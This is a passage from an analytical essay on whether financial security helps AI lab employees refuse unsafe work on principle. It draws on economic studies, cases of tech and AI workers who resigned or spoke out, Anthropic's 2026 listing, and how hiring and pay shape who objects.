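Researchers can use house prices to study changes in wealth that have little to do with an employee's work. Dimmock, Gerken and van Alfen (2021), in *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct*, used home addresses to follow American financial advisers over time. They compared advisers who worked at the same firm and lived in the same postal area but had gained or lost different amounts on their homes. Advisers committed more misconduct when the returns on their homes were lower.

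Falling house prices hurt customers too, and customers who have lost money may be quicker to complain. *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct* therefore looked separately at customers in other states, whose homes were in different housing markets, and still found the effect. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, some of the extra misconduct was deliberate, such as churning (trading in a customer's account mainly to earn commissions). The effect was stronger among advisers whose careers were at less risk if they were caught.

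The study is about people who cheat customers for their own benefit, whereas a refuser declines to take part in something the employer wants. But an honest adviser also gives up money for moral reasons by passing up an easy commission. The results suggest that people find this harder after a financial loss, which fits the likelihood claim. They don't support the strict claim, since presumably most advisers whose homes lost value did not start cheating customers.

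In *Do Household Wealth Shocks Affect Productivity?* (2021), Bernstein, McQuade and Townsend studied inventors, whose jobs are closer to those of AI researchers. They compared inventors who worked for the same company in the same metropolitan area but whose homes lost different amounts of value in the 2008 crisis. Those with larger losses became less productive, and their work brought less economic value to their employers. The first version of the study, *Does Economic Insecurity Affect Employee Innovation?* (2017), reports that they were less likely to succeed with innovative projects, especially high-impact, complex or exploratory ones.

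One explanation is that worried employees avoid projects that might fail and cost them their jobs. Another is that people who may lose their home find it hard to concentrate, which would also harm complex work most. If the first explanation is right, worried employees may also avoid raising moral objections. An engineer who is afraid to propose an unusual experiment will probably be even more afraid to tell a director that the whole project should stop. But this is an analogy, and the researchers did not measure objections.

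Bernstein and colleagues found a larger effect among inventors who had little home equity before the crisis, meaning that they owed almost as much on their mortgages as their homes were worth. For example, if two colleagues' $500,000 houses both fall to $300,000, each loses $200,000 in house value. The colleague with no mortgage still owns a $300,000 house, but the one with a $450,000 mortgage now owes $150,000 more than the house is worth and can't pay off the debt by selling it.

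This difference matters for the likelihood claim because it suggests that exposure to hardship affects behaviour more than the size of a loss does. The effect was also larger among inventors with fewer opportunities to work elsewhere, as one would expect from Hirschman's emphasis on having somewhere else to go.

### Leaving before speaking

Some employees respond to wrongdoing by changing employers. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) compares honest and dishonest American financial advisers from 2004 to 2019. After a large increase in the share of misconduct within a firm (one standard deviation), honest advisers became more likely than dishonest colleagues to leave in the following year, by 14.6% of the average departure rate. If 10% of advisers normally leave each year, that is a difference of about 1.5 percentage points.

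These honest advisers may have been protecting their own reputations, and the comparison does not measure their wealth. But their departures left the more tolerant firms with fewer honest staff. The same could happen at a frontier lab if the people most troubled by its work are also the most likely to resign. Later refusals could then become less likely even if every remaining employee were rich.

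Employees may also speak more freely once they have left. *When Employees Speak Up*, a study of anonymous witnesses in American shareholder lawsuits over financial fraud, notes that these witnesses are predominantly former employees. This fits the idea that fear of dismissal keeps current staff quiet, since former employees no longer have a job there to lose. But lawyers may also find former employees easier to approach, so the pattern isn't strong evidence about fear. Anonymity protects witnesses from retaliation but makes their testimony less credible.

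### Applying the results to frontier labs

The studies of unemployment benefits provide the best evidence for the likelihood claim, but the benefits themselves would matter little to most frontier lab staff. A worker on $1,000 a week might have an even chance of finding an equally good job after a dismissal, and otherwise receive the maximum benefit. In that case, under Dahl and Knepper's formula without the harassment itself, North Carolina's cut in the maximum from $535 to $350 a week raises the expected loss from $232.50 a week to $325, or about 40%. For an engineer on $7,000 a week with the same chance, the expected loss rises from $3,232.50 to $3,325, or less than 3%, even before counting equity.

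The old maximum of $14,000 would reduce worker A's shortfall after a nine-month job search from about $30,000 to about $16,000. For worker B, it would cover seventeen days' spending and equal about 0.2 percent of the $6 million B would give up.

The effect may still hold for better-paid workers if the sums grow in proportion to pay. For someone on $1,000 a week, $14,000 is fourteen weeks' wages. An engineer on $7,000 a week would need $98,000 for the same protection, which savings or a generous severance payment could cover. No study has tested whether a payment of that size changes an engineer's behaviour. Dahl and Knepper compared industries with above- and below-median wages and found that unemployment had a similar effect in both, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. Most workers in the better-paid industries also earn far less than AI researchers.

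It helps to separate the kinds of money that the studies examined, because each corresponds to something different at a lab.

| What changed for the worker | What it affected | Closest equivalent at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | Risk of hardship after dismissal | Savings or severance pay |
| Rewards under the False Claims Act | Possible gain from reporting | A reward for reporting a crime, but nothing for declining lawful work |
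| Stock options | Gain forgone by reporting | Equity, especially if unvested |
| House prices | Wealth, and risk of hardship for people in debt | A sharp fall in the company's share price |

A pay rise at a lab may bring both more savings and more shares. The studies of benefits and debt suggest that the savings would make refusal more likely, while Call and colleagues' results suggest that the shares would make it less likely. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so a lab can't tell from these studies whether raising pay would produce more refusals or fewer.

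The kind of objection also matters. A safety complaint, a harassment charge and a lawsuit under the False Claims Act all allege that somebody broke the law. They go to an authority that can investigate, and the law forbids employers to retaliate. An engineer who thinks it is wrong to train a more powerful model may be objecting to something legal, and so may have no regulator to tell, no reward and no protection from dismissal. Workers who resign generally don't qualify for unemployment benefits, and those fired for disobeying an instruction may have to argue for them.

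People who refuse lawful work have less legal protection than the whistleblowers in these studies, so they depend more on their own money, and financial security could matter more for them. But refusing can also be simpler, because an engineer who moves to another company doesn't need a lawyer or documents that would persuade a court, and may never have to explain the decision.

The motives differ too. Many people who report harassment or dangerous equipment want to protect themselves, and whistleblowers under the False Claims Act may hope for a large payment. A researcher who resigns over the risk of a catastrophe gets almost none of the benefit personally, since any added safety is shared with everyone else. People with that motive may be less sensitive to money than the workers in these studies, but a modest financial loss might also be enough to stop them because they have so little to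 gain. Experiments on who accepts morally doubtful jobs are closer to this choice but involve much smaller sums.

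## What technology and AI workers who refused had to lose

Some technology workers have refused with more than a million dollars at stake, and others while earning a few dollars an hour. The strict claim that workers cannot refuse without financial security depends on what they had left after refusing, though what they gave up usually gets the most attention.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose equity that had already vested. In its exit letter to staff who resigned, OpenAI (2024) told anyone with vested units, the company's form of equity, to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".

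Workers who signed the release kept their vested units and received nothing else. In return they promised not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to any third party in a way likely to harm its reputation. The promise had no end date and covered even true statements. Workers also had to keep the terms secret from everyone except their immediate family and their legal, tax and accounting advisers, so they couldn't explain to former colleagues or journalists why they were silent.

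Former employees who signed the agreement could still lose their equity, because OpenAI could take it back and claim damages if they broke the terms. The release allowed them to give information to government agencies, but they gave up any money an agency might win on their behalf. They also waived their own whistleblowing claims against the company, as far as the law allowed.

The letter mentioned 60 days, but the release became void unless the worker signed it within seven. The company's health insurance ended on the last day of the month the worker left. Someone who resigned late in the month might therefore have had to find a lawyer, understand an unusual form of equity and arrange new insurance in the same week.

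Vox published the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published documents from the company that held the staff's equity. Altman had signed them in 2023, and they gave that company broad powers to cancel former employees' units or stop them from selling. A critic who could never sell their units would have no more money to live on than one who had lost them. Later that month OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreement, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

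### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo, who had researched AI governance at OpenAI since 2022, resigned in spring 2024 and refused to sign. When simeon_c, a user of the online forum LessWrong, suggested that donors compensate him, Kokotajlo joined the discussion and explained that he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining the company but had accepted no new obligations on leaving. He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say and was a little scared of media attention.

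He estimated that the equity was worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another user that this meant giving up $85 for every $15 the family had left. The New York Times later valued the stake at about $1.7 million, which implies that the family had at most $300,000 without it. Some of that may have been in a house or a pension, but if they could have spent all $300,000, it would have lasted two and a half years at worker A's rate of $10,000 a month.

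Kokotajlo told the forum that his family was "doing fine" and that nobody should worry about them. He was probably secure enough to refuse without hardship, so his case doesn't refute the strict claim. It is better evidence against the idea that a large enough stake will keep almost anyone quiet. If each halving of a person's money hurts equally, losing 85% of it hurts as much as almost three halvings. By the same measure, worker B, who has $2 million and would forgo $6 million, faces only two.

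Commenters disagreed about whether Kokotajlo's refusal was worthwhile. One asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Another replied that anyone who has promised not to criticise a major AI company should probably not hold a leading position in AI safety, so refusing had kept valuable work open to him. Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

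He kept the equity in the end, according to Huxiu's summary of New York Magazine's interview with him. But when he refused, he expected to lose it, so his decision is still good evidence of what he was willing to give up. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, who was 27, worked on making AI models more capable. He joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned in September. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic's equity starts to vest after six months and he had been there for four, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" with talk of how powerful its models were.

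If he had stayed two more months, he would have received the first part of his grant. If the grant vested evenly over four years, that part would have been an eighth of the total, and it would have arrived in November, the month Anthropic listed. The size of the grant isn't public. Few people can have had a clearer financial reason to wait, and the earlier studies of vesting suggest that many workers in his position would have waited.

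Mills also reports that Coxon still held equity in OpenAI. He had worked there for more than two years, possibly long enough to qualify for the company's October 2025 share sale, but it is unclear whether he sold any shares. Still, a researcher with shares in one frontier lab and experience at two is unlikely to run out of money, so his case is a poor test of the strict claim.

The OpenAI shares also complicate Coxon's statement that he had nothing to gain, because damage to Anthropic might help its main rival. But he warned about the whole industry, and OpenAI's shares would probably lose value too if the public or governments acted on that warning, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to raise their value.

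Coxon objected mainly to what he expected Anthropic to do next. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he thought the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. According to Huxiu, a conversation with the head of research about the coming year's plans finally persuaded him. Some people in such discussions no longer expected government regulation or international cooperation to come in time.

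Mills contrasts him with earlier researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably after their shares had vested. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning neural network researcher, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks, according to Fortune (2026). He was 75 and had shared in the $44 million that Google paid for his company a decade earlier. Other researchers had new work to go to. Josh Engels of Google DeepMind moved into independent safety research in September 2026, as Benton did, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

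### The October 2026 dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

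The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with the outside evaluator METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from the two accounts whether this was retaliation, because that depends on what information the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. If the researchers are right, they lost their jobs for doing the work they were hired to do, without deciding to sacrifice anything. A colleague might reasonably conclude that even ordinary safety work carries some risk of dismissal, and save money in case it happens.

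Neither side appears to have published figures for the researchers' equity. Under the usual rules, they would have lost any unvested equity. OpenAI's 2024 promise not to cancel vested units should have protected the rest, which would put them in a better position than Kokotajlo expected to be in.

### What former lab employees missed besides money

On 5 October 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had left in different years. According to Huxiu, some left because they feared losing control of the technology, some because they objected to military work, and some because they thought they could study unemployment and other social effects better from outside. Many had known about the dangers when they joined, and had joined partly because of them, but later lost trust in the companies' leaders.

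One interviewee compared leaving a lab to giving up a nationality. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was nobody now and asking who would protect him. People who leave also lose computing power, inside information and daily contact with colleagues. Coxon thought staying was partly a way of coping with helplessness, because someone who watches the next model being trained at least feels involved.

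Savings can't replace these things, so even very rich employees may find it hard to leave. Some of the eight found a partial substitute in new institutions. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, an organisation that advocates independent audits of AI companies' safety work. Huxiu warns against treating those who left as saints who gave up their entire fortunes, citing Kokotajlo's equity.

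### Earlier refusals at Facebook, Google and Amazon

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal research before she left in 2021. She gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Wall Street Journal, then testified before Congress. She told the New York Times that she would be fine for the foreseeable future because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time. She also had lawyers from Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit organisation, which helped with the legal costs that ruin many whistleblowers. Her case shows how financial security can support a disclosure, but not whether she would have stayed silent without it.

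Sophie Zhang had less protection. As a data scientist at Facebook, she found governments and politicians using fake accounts to mislead their own citizens. Facebook fired her in 2020, citing poor performance, and offered her $64,000 in severance if she signed a non-disparagement agreement. She refused the money, described her findings in a long internal memo on her last day, and went public under her own name in the Guardian in 2021.

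Zhang turned down less than a twentieth of what Kokotajlo risked, but the smaller sum may have been just as hard to refuse. She had already lost her salary, and the $64,000 severance would have covered worker A's expenses for more than six months. If she had the same amount in savings, which is only a guess, the severance would have doubled the time she could live without a salary. She was also certain to receive it, whereas Kokotajlo's units were hard to value and he could not choose when to sell them.

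Tim Bray, a vice-president at Amazon, resigned in May 2020 after the company fired workers who had criticised safety in its warehouses during the pandemic. He estimated on his blog that leaving would cost him more than a million dollars before tax, "not to mention the best job I've ever had". Bray had spent decades in senior technical jobs and was probably financially secure. Like Coxon, he mostly gave up future gains.

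Google employees tried to provide financial security for one another. In November 2018, while employees were protesting against Dragonfly, a censored search engine Google was developing for China, the engineer Liz Fong-Jones offered to match up to $100,000 in pledges to a strike fund. Colleagues' pledges quickly brought the total above $200,000.

The strike fund would have covered worker A's spending for twenty months. But some 20,000 Google employees had joined a walkout over sexual harassment earlier that month, and if they had all gone on strike, the fund would have paid each of them $10. It was more useful for supporting a few people whom the company singled out or who could not afford to resign. The strike did not take place, so nobody learned whether the money would have made workers bolder.

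### Refusals by low-paid workers

The best tests of the strict claim that principled refusal requires financial security come from workers who could not have saved much. In 2019 Daniel Motaung, a South African, moved to Nairobi to review violent and disturbing posts for Facebook through the outsourcing firm Sama. Time magazine reported in 2022 that he earned about $2.20 an hour. Motaung led more than a hundred colleagues in demanding better pay and conditions and threatening to strike. Sama fired him, and the campaign collapsed.

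Motaung also depended on the job for his right to work in Kenya. He very probably could not have lived there for months without pay, and he had no equity. He later described the work publicly although he had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and in 2022 he sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta.

Motaung was partly bargaining for himself in the strike, so a defender of the strict claim could object that he was not refusing on principle. That objection is less convincing when applied to his decision to speak publicly, which exposed him to legal action and could do more for the moderators still at Sama than for him.

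In 2019, Thomas Le Bonniec transcribed recordings made by Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for a contractor in Ireland. Many of the people he heard did not know that Siri was recording them. He resigned after about two months because he thought the work itself was wrong, and in 2020 he wrote to European data protection regulators under his own name. His motive fits the definition of principled refusal better than Motaung's does, but there is less evidence about his finances. At 25, he might have been able to live with his parents.

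Three former Facebook moderators in Florida broke their non-disclosure agreements in 2019 to describe their workplace to The Verge. The job had paid about $28,800 a year. They had already left, so their wages were not at risk, but a lawsuit could easily have cost them more than a year's pay. Chris Smalls risked his job when he organised a walkout over pandemic safety at an Amazon warehouse in New York in March 2020. Amazon fired him the same day, saying he had broken its quarantine rules. His dismissal was one of those that led Bray to resign.

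None of these people has published a full account of their savings and family support, so each case leaves some doubt. Together, though, the cases make the strict claim very hard to believe, because it would be true only if every one of these people had a hidden source of money.

Low pay may even make refusing easier in one respect, because the worker has less to give up. A moderator who leaves a $28,800 job loses little that another employer could not match, while a frontier lab researcher may never get such a good offer again. The moderator is still more exposed to hardship after quitting.

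| Who refused | What they refused | What they risked or gave up | What they still had | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI | To promise silence | About 85% of family wealth | Up to about $300,000 | Kept the equity and led a forecasting group |
| Coxon, Anthropic | To keep building stronger models | All his Anthropic equity | OpenAI equity | His warning reached a huge audience |
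| Haugen, Facebook | To keep research secret | Legal action and future jobs | Cryptocurrency gains and non-profit lawyers | Testified before Congress |
| Zhang, Facebook | To promise silence | $64,000 in severance | Unknown savings | Published her findings |
| Bray, Amazon | To stay after others were fired | Over $1 million | Probably substantial savings | Left Amazon |
| Motaung, Sama | To accept conditions, then to stay silent | His job and right to work in Kenya | Probably very little | Fired, then sued |
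| Le Bonniec, Apple contractor | To transcribe private recordings | His job | Unknown | Complained to regulators |

### The people who stayed

These cases can't show whether financial security makes refusal more likely, because they leave out workers who wanted to refuse and didn't. Those workers rarely give interviews, and many probably tell only their partners.

Money can affect who publicizes a refusal even when it doesn't affect who refuses. Suppose twenty financially secure workers and twenty insecure ones resign on principle. Half of the secure workers go public because they can afford a lawyer and a long job search, but only a tenth of the insecure workers do. Newspaper readers would hear about ten secure refusers and two insecure ones, and might wrongly conclude that refusal is mostly for the rich.

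Journalists add to the distortion by preferring stories with large sacrifices. They are more likely to cover a researcher who gives up $10 million than a contractor who turns down a military project and finds other work a month later. The most famous cases are therefore better evidence about people with a lot to lose than about workers in general.

OpenAI's old exit agreements hid people in an especially misleading way, because departing employees who needed the equity would have been more likely to sign, and anyone who signed had to keep the terms secret. The public heard about Kokotajlo because he refused to sign, but it could not have heard from a colleague who shared his concerns and signed because they needed the money for a sick parent, at least until OpenAI released people from their promises.

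Concern is more common than resignation. Far more lab employees signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development than have publicly resigned in protest, and the Anthropic safety leads Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon without leaving. Some of these people may have seen no need to resign, while others may have wanted to leave but felt unable to.

If Marks is right that senior staff are the most concerned, their choices are useful evidence, because they also tend to have the most savings. If security were usually enough to turn concern into resignation, we would expect them to leave in large numbers, and many have stayed. But they also tend to have the most unvested equity and the most influence over what the company does. We can't tell from a senior researcher's savings whether they are staying to protect a fortune or using that influence well.

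### Anthropic's listing as a test

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 avoids part of this problem because it made thousands of people richer at once, whether or not they wanted to refuse.

Press estimates of how rich Anthropic's employees became differ mainly because they use different share prices and count different people. The earlier total of $232 billion is the value of employees' holdings at the offer price. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives more than $270 billion, based on the first day's closing price of $97.17. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) uses the same closing price but reaches $433 billion by adding the seven founders, who held about $20 billion each at the offer price.

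The same article gives a total closer to $350 billion once the shares had fallen to about $88. That seems too low, because the same holdings at that price would be worth roughly $390 billion.

Averages are a poor guide to how many people could afford to leave. Estimates of how the money is distributed are more useful, though they come from models.

| Holding | Estimated number of employees | Origin of the estimate |
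|---|---|---|
| Over $1 million | About 5,100 of 5,300 | CNBC |
| Over $10 million | Up to 2,800 | Hill, an investment firm |
| Over $100 million | At least 400 | CNBC |
| Over $100 million | 598 | Hill |

The CNBC figures appear together in *Anthropic's IPO Made 5,100 Employees Paper Millionaires* (Faisal, 2026). CNBC's "at least 400" is compatible with Hill's 598. The difference hardly matters for refusal, because a person can get through a job search with far less than $100 million.

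How much stock employees can sell matters more. Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 results, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*. The 10% cap applied to the combined holdings of directors, officers, and current and former staff, and came with other conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

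An employee with $10 million in equity could therefore sell about $1 million at once, if at least that much had vested. Before tax, that would pay worker A's expenses for more than eight years. If Hill's estimate is right, up to half of Anthropic's staff may have been able to raise that much in a day. Someone who joined in June could not sell any equity, because none vests in the first six months.

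Some of these people were already secure before the listing, because long-serving employees had been able to sell shares in the company's earlier buybacks. Those who sold and still stayed must have had reasons other than financial insecurity. The most informative group is staff who joined too late to sell in the buybacks but early enough to have vested shares in November.

On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question many investors were asking. By early December, no mass departure had become public. Coxon and Benton, the best-known employees to leave recently, had resigned more than two months before the listing, so the cash from it can't explain their decisions.

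Two weeks is too short to learn much. If a tenth of Anthropic's staff leave in an ordinary year, about 44 people go every month. Ten extra resignations on principle would be hard to detect among them unless those people explained why they left. Even a large rise would be ambiguous, since newly rich employees also leave to retire, start companies or spend a year with their children. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) distinguishes effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, from colleagues hoping to profit from the listing. A wave of departures among the second group would be little evidence of principled refusal.

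OpenAI's staff can be roughly compared with Anthropic's. They have followed the same advances in AI and the same public arguments, but their company has not listed. If resignations over safety rose at Anthropic and stayed level at OpenAI, money would be a plausible explanation. The comparison is only rough because OpenAI's staff had their own share sale in August, and because staff at the two companies have different things to object to.

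The timing of any objections could be more revealing. If employees have been keeping quiet to protect the price of shares they can't yet sell, public criticism should increase after each release of locked-up shares (the next is on 15 December). If unvested equity is the main restraint, the releases should make little difference, because each new grant will still be years from vesting.

Employees who object to Anthropic's plans can now more easily afford to leave, but their new wealth gives them little formal power to change the company from inside. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, so employees cannot outvote it. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of share that carries votes only on limited matters.

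## Hiring people who would refuse

An employer that wants staff to object to unsafe work can look for people willing to do so, although some of those most likely to refuse never apply. It can also structure pay so that employees lose less money by objecting. A frontier lab has a practical reason to do both, because an engineer who speaks up before a launch may have spotted a danger that managers missed.

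### Who takes work that seems wrong

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, compared Swiss wages with survey ratings of how immoral each industry seemed. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid between 7.4% and 14.8% more an hour, depending on which industries the researchers included and who rated them. The researchers adjusted for differences such as workers' age, experience and managerial duties, but jobs in weapons or tobacco may also be unpleasant for reasons other than morality. So they also created small labour markets in a laboratory, where only the morality of the work varied.

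In the first experiment, 240 participants played a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll, at the risk of reducing a donation for malaria treatment. Sixty-six lied for gain, and nearly all the rest told the truth. Groups of six then competed for work advising a client who had to pick one of ten options. Some groups had to recommend a harmless option. Others had to recommend the only option that would earn the client nothing and take away one child's treatment, and to claim that it would save the most children.

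Almost everyone was willing to give the harmless advice. The liars named a wage for the dishonest advice in 90.6% of rounds, and the honest group did so in 61.6%. More than a fifth of the honest group never offered to give it, although they could have asked for 50 francs, about 17 times the normal rate for harmless advice. With fewer people willing to do it, the dishonest job paid 2.58 francs more per round on average.

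A second experiment, with 354 participants, tested the argument that somebody else will do the work anyway. The job was to pass on a false statement about gun deaths and move donations from a gun safety group to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. Computer workers took any job that people turned down, so refusing prevented nothing. Anyone who accepted could give up 0.20 francs of their pay to reduce the amount moved. People who cared only about results should therefore have taken the job and limited the damage, but the honest group were 21.5 percentage points less likely to end up in it. One participant asked to leave the study, giving up substantial earnings, knowing this would not change the donations.

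A lab that looks reckless may therefore lose potential objectors before it can interview them, even if it tells them that they could make the work safer. Emphasising the good it does may not attract them either. Honest participants were no keener than the others to do the job when it was to move money towards gun safety.

More surprisingly, people who took the harmful job gave up pay to do the more ethical thing about 34% of the time, compared with 17% among people in the beneficial job. The harmful job paid more, and when Schneider and colleagues adjusted for wages, the gap shrank to 10 points, which could be chance. The better-paid people may have given up pay more often because they could more easily afford to, as the likelihood claim would suggest, or because they wanted to ease their consciences. Who took the job still mattered, because honest participants gave up pay 40% of the time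 and the others 16%, though both groups usually kept the money.

### What higher pay does to the applicants

The economists Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, explain why an employer with a mission might want to pay less than its rivals. In their model, the worker's effort e is the chance that a project succeeds. The worker receives a bonus b if it does, and also values success for its own sake by an amount m, so the worker chooses

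e = b + m

If the employer values success at V and the worker has no good alternative, the most profitable bonus is

b = (V − m) ÷ 2

or nothing if m is larger than V. Suppose that V is 0.6. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. A worker with an m of 0.2 gets a bonus of only 0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time. The employer pays less and gets more.

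Competition from other companies makes both committed and uncommitted workers more expensive to hire. If a rival's offer is worth 0.18 to the worker in the same units, and we ignore any fixed wage, the committed worker's bonus has to rise from 0.2 to 0.4. An uncommitted worker would want 0.6, so the employer still gets a discount for commitment.

Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can see who is committed. Delfgaauw and Dur (2007) drop that assumption in *Signaling and screening of workers' motivation*. In their model, a higher advertised wage makes a vacancy easier to fill but lowers the average applicant's motivation, because it attracts people who care less.

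A higher salary can lower applicants' average commitment while raising the number who are committed. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 40 of them are committed to its mission. A higher salary attracts another 200, of whom 20 are committed. The employer now has 60 committed applicants, but they make up a fifth of the pool instead of two-fifths. The higher salary has helped if the employer can identify the committed applicants, but if it hires at random, it will get half as many committed staff as before.

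Field trials have found effects in both directions. In *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Deserranno varied the pay that candidates in Uganda expected for work as village health promoters. People took higher pay as a sign that the job did less good for the community, which discouraged the most public-spirited from applying. Higher expected pay attracted 36% more applicants, according to a summary of the paper by a research institute in Bangladesh.

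A 2011 recruitment drive for community development agents in Mexico had the opposite result. IZA World of Labor's *Are workers motivated by the greater good?* describes how 106 recruitment sites advertised either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month, chosen at random. The higher salary attracted abler candidates who also scored higher on public service motivation. In Zambia, recruitment posters for health workers that stressed career benefits attracted less public-spirited applicants on average. But Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee found in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* that this trade-off existed only among the less talented, so an employer that picked the most talented applicants would have lost little public spirit.

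One explanation for the mixed results is that skill and motivation go together in some occupations but not in others. *The Lemons Problem in a Labor Market with Intrinsic Motivation* shows in a model that higher pay can attract people who are both more skilled and more motivated, but only if more skilled people tend to be more motivated. We don't know whether this is true of AI researchers, and frontier labs pay far more than any employer in these trials.

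Caring about a mission is also different from being willing to refuse. The committed workers in Besley and Ghatak's model want the project to succeed, while a safety objector may want to stop it. The two motives coincide when the company departs from the mission that attracted its staff. Besley and Ghatak expect committed workers to lose motivation and resist such a change, but they expect the resistance to fade as the employer recruits people who like the new mission. A lab that changes direction slowly while hiring quickly might never face much opposition.

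Existing staff can slow this by passing on their values. In *The Evolution of Motivation* (Besley and Ghatak, 2017), newcomers learn from existing staff, and committed attitudes spread more easily when bonuses are limited. Passing on values is difficult when newcomers far outnumber existing staff. Anthropic has grown to more than 5,000 people in five years, and former employees and others who know the company told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

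### Anthropic's interview question

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a source who spoke to Mills. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee the company has picked for the task. One applicant remembered the interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that would cost revenue, perhaps because interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script. Two former employees said the question was not always part of the process, though online posts suggest interviewers were asking it in 2025.

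Candidates who are asked whether they would accept the loss that comes with refusing can easily give the answer the interviewer wants. Suppose 30 of every 100 would accept it and say so, and 56 of the other 70 say the same because they want the job. Then 86 pass, and the interviewer's confidence that a passing candidate means it should rise only from 30% to 35%. If another ten learn the right answer from a coach or a news article, that confidence should be 31%.

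According to Fore, some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching for Anthropic's hiring process. The founder of one coaching company called this sensible when the job could raise someone's salary by $200,000.

The question may even count against the people Anthropic needs. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had honestly told their interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and would want to do good while building a sustainable business. The interviewer did not seem to like this. The candidate may care more about money than others do, but they also told a powerful person something unwelcome when a lucrative job was at stake, as a safety objector has to do.

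In the imagined situation, the company's leaders have already chosen safety and the employee only has to go along with them, whereas a principled refuser usually faces leaders who have chosen to go ahead. Someone might willingly lose a fortune because Amodei thought it necessary, yet never tell him that a launch was a mistake. The candidate also doesn't own any of the stock yet, and giving up hypothetical shares is easier than giving up $10 million of real ones after three years of work.

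Anthropic also asks candidates about a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it, which is probably more useful. People can rehearse or invent a story, but an interviewer can ask who else was involved, what the candidate stood to lose and what happened next, and can check some of this with a former colleague. Past behaviour that involved some personal sacrifice is better evidence than a candidate's prediction about themselves. In the Swiss experiments, a game with real money at stake predicted who would later take the dishonest job. A lab could test candidates in a similar way by giving them an ambiguous safety result and having an interviewer play a manager who wants to launch on Friday. Interview coaches would learn about this test too, but a well-argued objection is harder to fake than a sentence about the mission.

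No interview will be very reliable at identifying people who would refuse. Besley and Ghatak (2014) acknowledge in *Solving Agency Problems* that it is "not so clear" how employers can select for public spirit. In one of their experiments, 74% of participants always kept their earnings, 18% gave them away only when the charity would receive more than they could have kept, and 8% always gave them away. If lab applicants are similar, an interviewer who wants people from the last group is looking for about one applicant in twelve.

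Anthropic does not negotiate pay. Mills reports that candidates can only accept or decline a standard offer. One argument for this policy comes from Delfgaauw and Dur (2005), the first version of their paper, in which keen applicants hide their enthusiasm so that the employer will offer more. A fixed offer removes that incentive, although applicants still have a reason to exaggerate their enthusiasm. The disadvantage is that applicants who would prefer more cash and fewer shares, so that they could leave more easily, presumably can't ask for that.

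### Paying people who may object

An employer has more control over how it pays people than over whom it hires. The engineer in the earlier example receives $1 million in shares every year. Three years after joining, just after a new grant, the engineer has $2.5 million in unvested shares and $1.5 million in savings, having lived on salary and sold every vested share. The two together are 2.7 times the savings alone, and a higher multiple means a stronger financial reason to stay. The table shows the multiple under other pay arrangements, ignoring tax and changes in the share price.

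| Arrangement | Savings | Unvested | Total as a multiple of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a year in shares, vesting over four years | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | 2.7 |
| Half as much | $750,000 | $1.25 million | 2.7 |
| Half in shares, half in cash | $2.25 million | $1.25 million | 1.6 |
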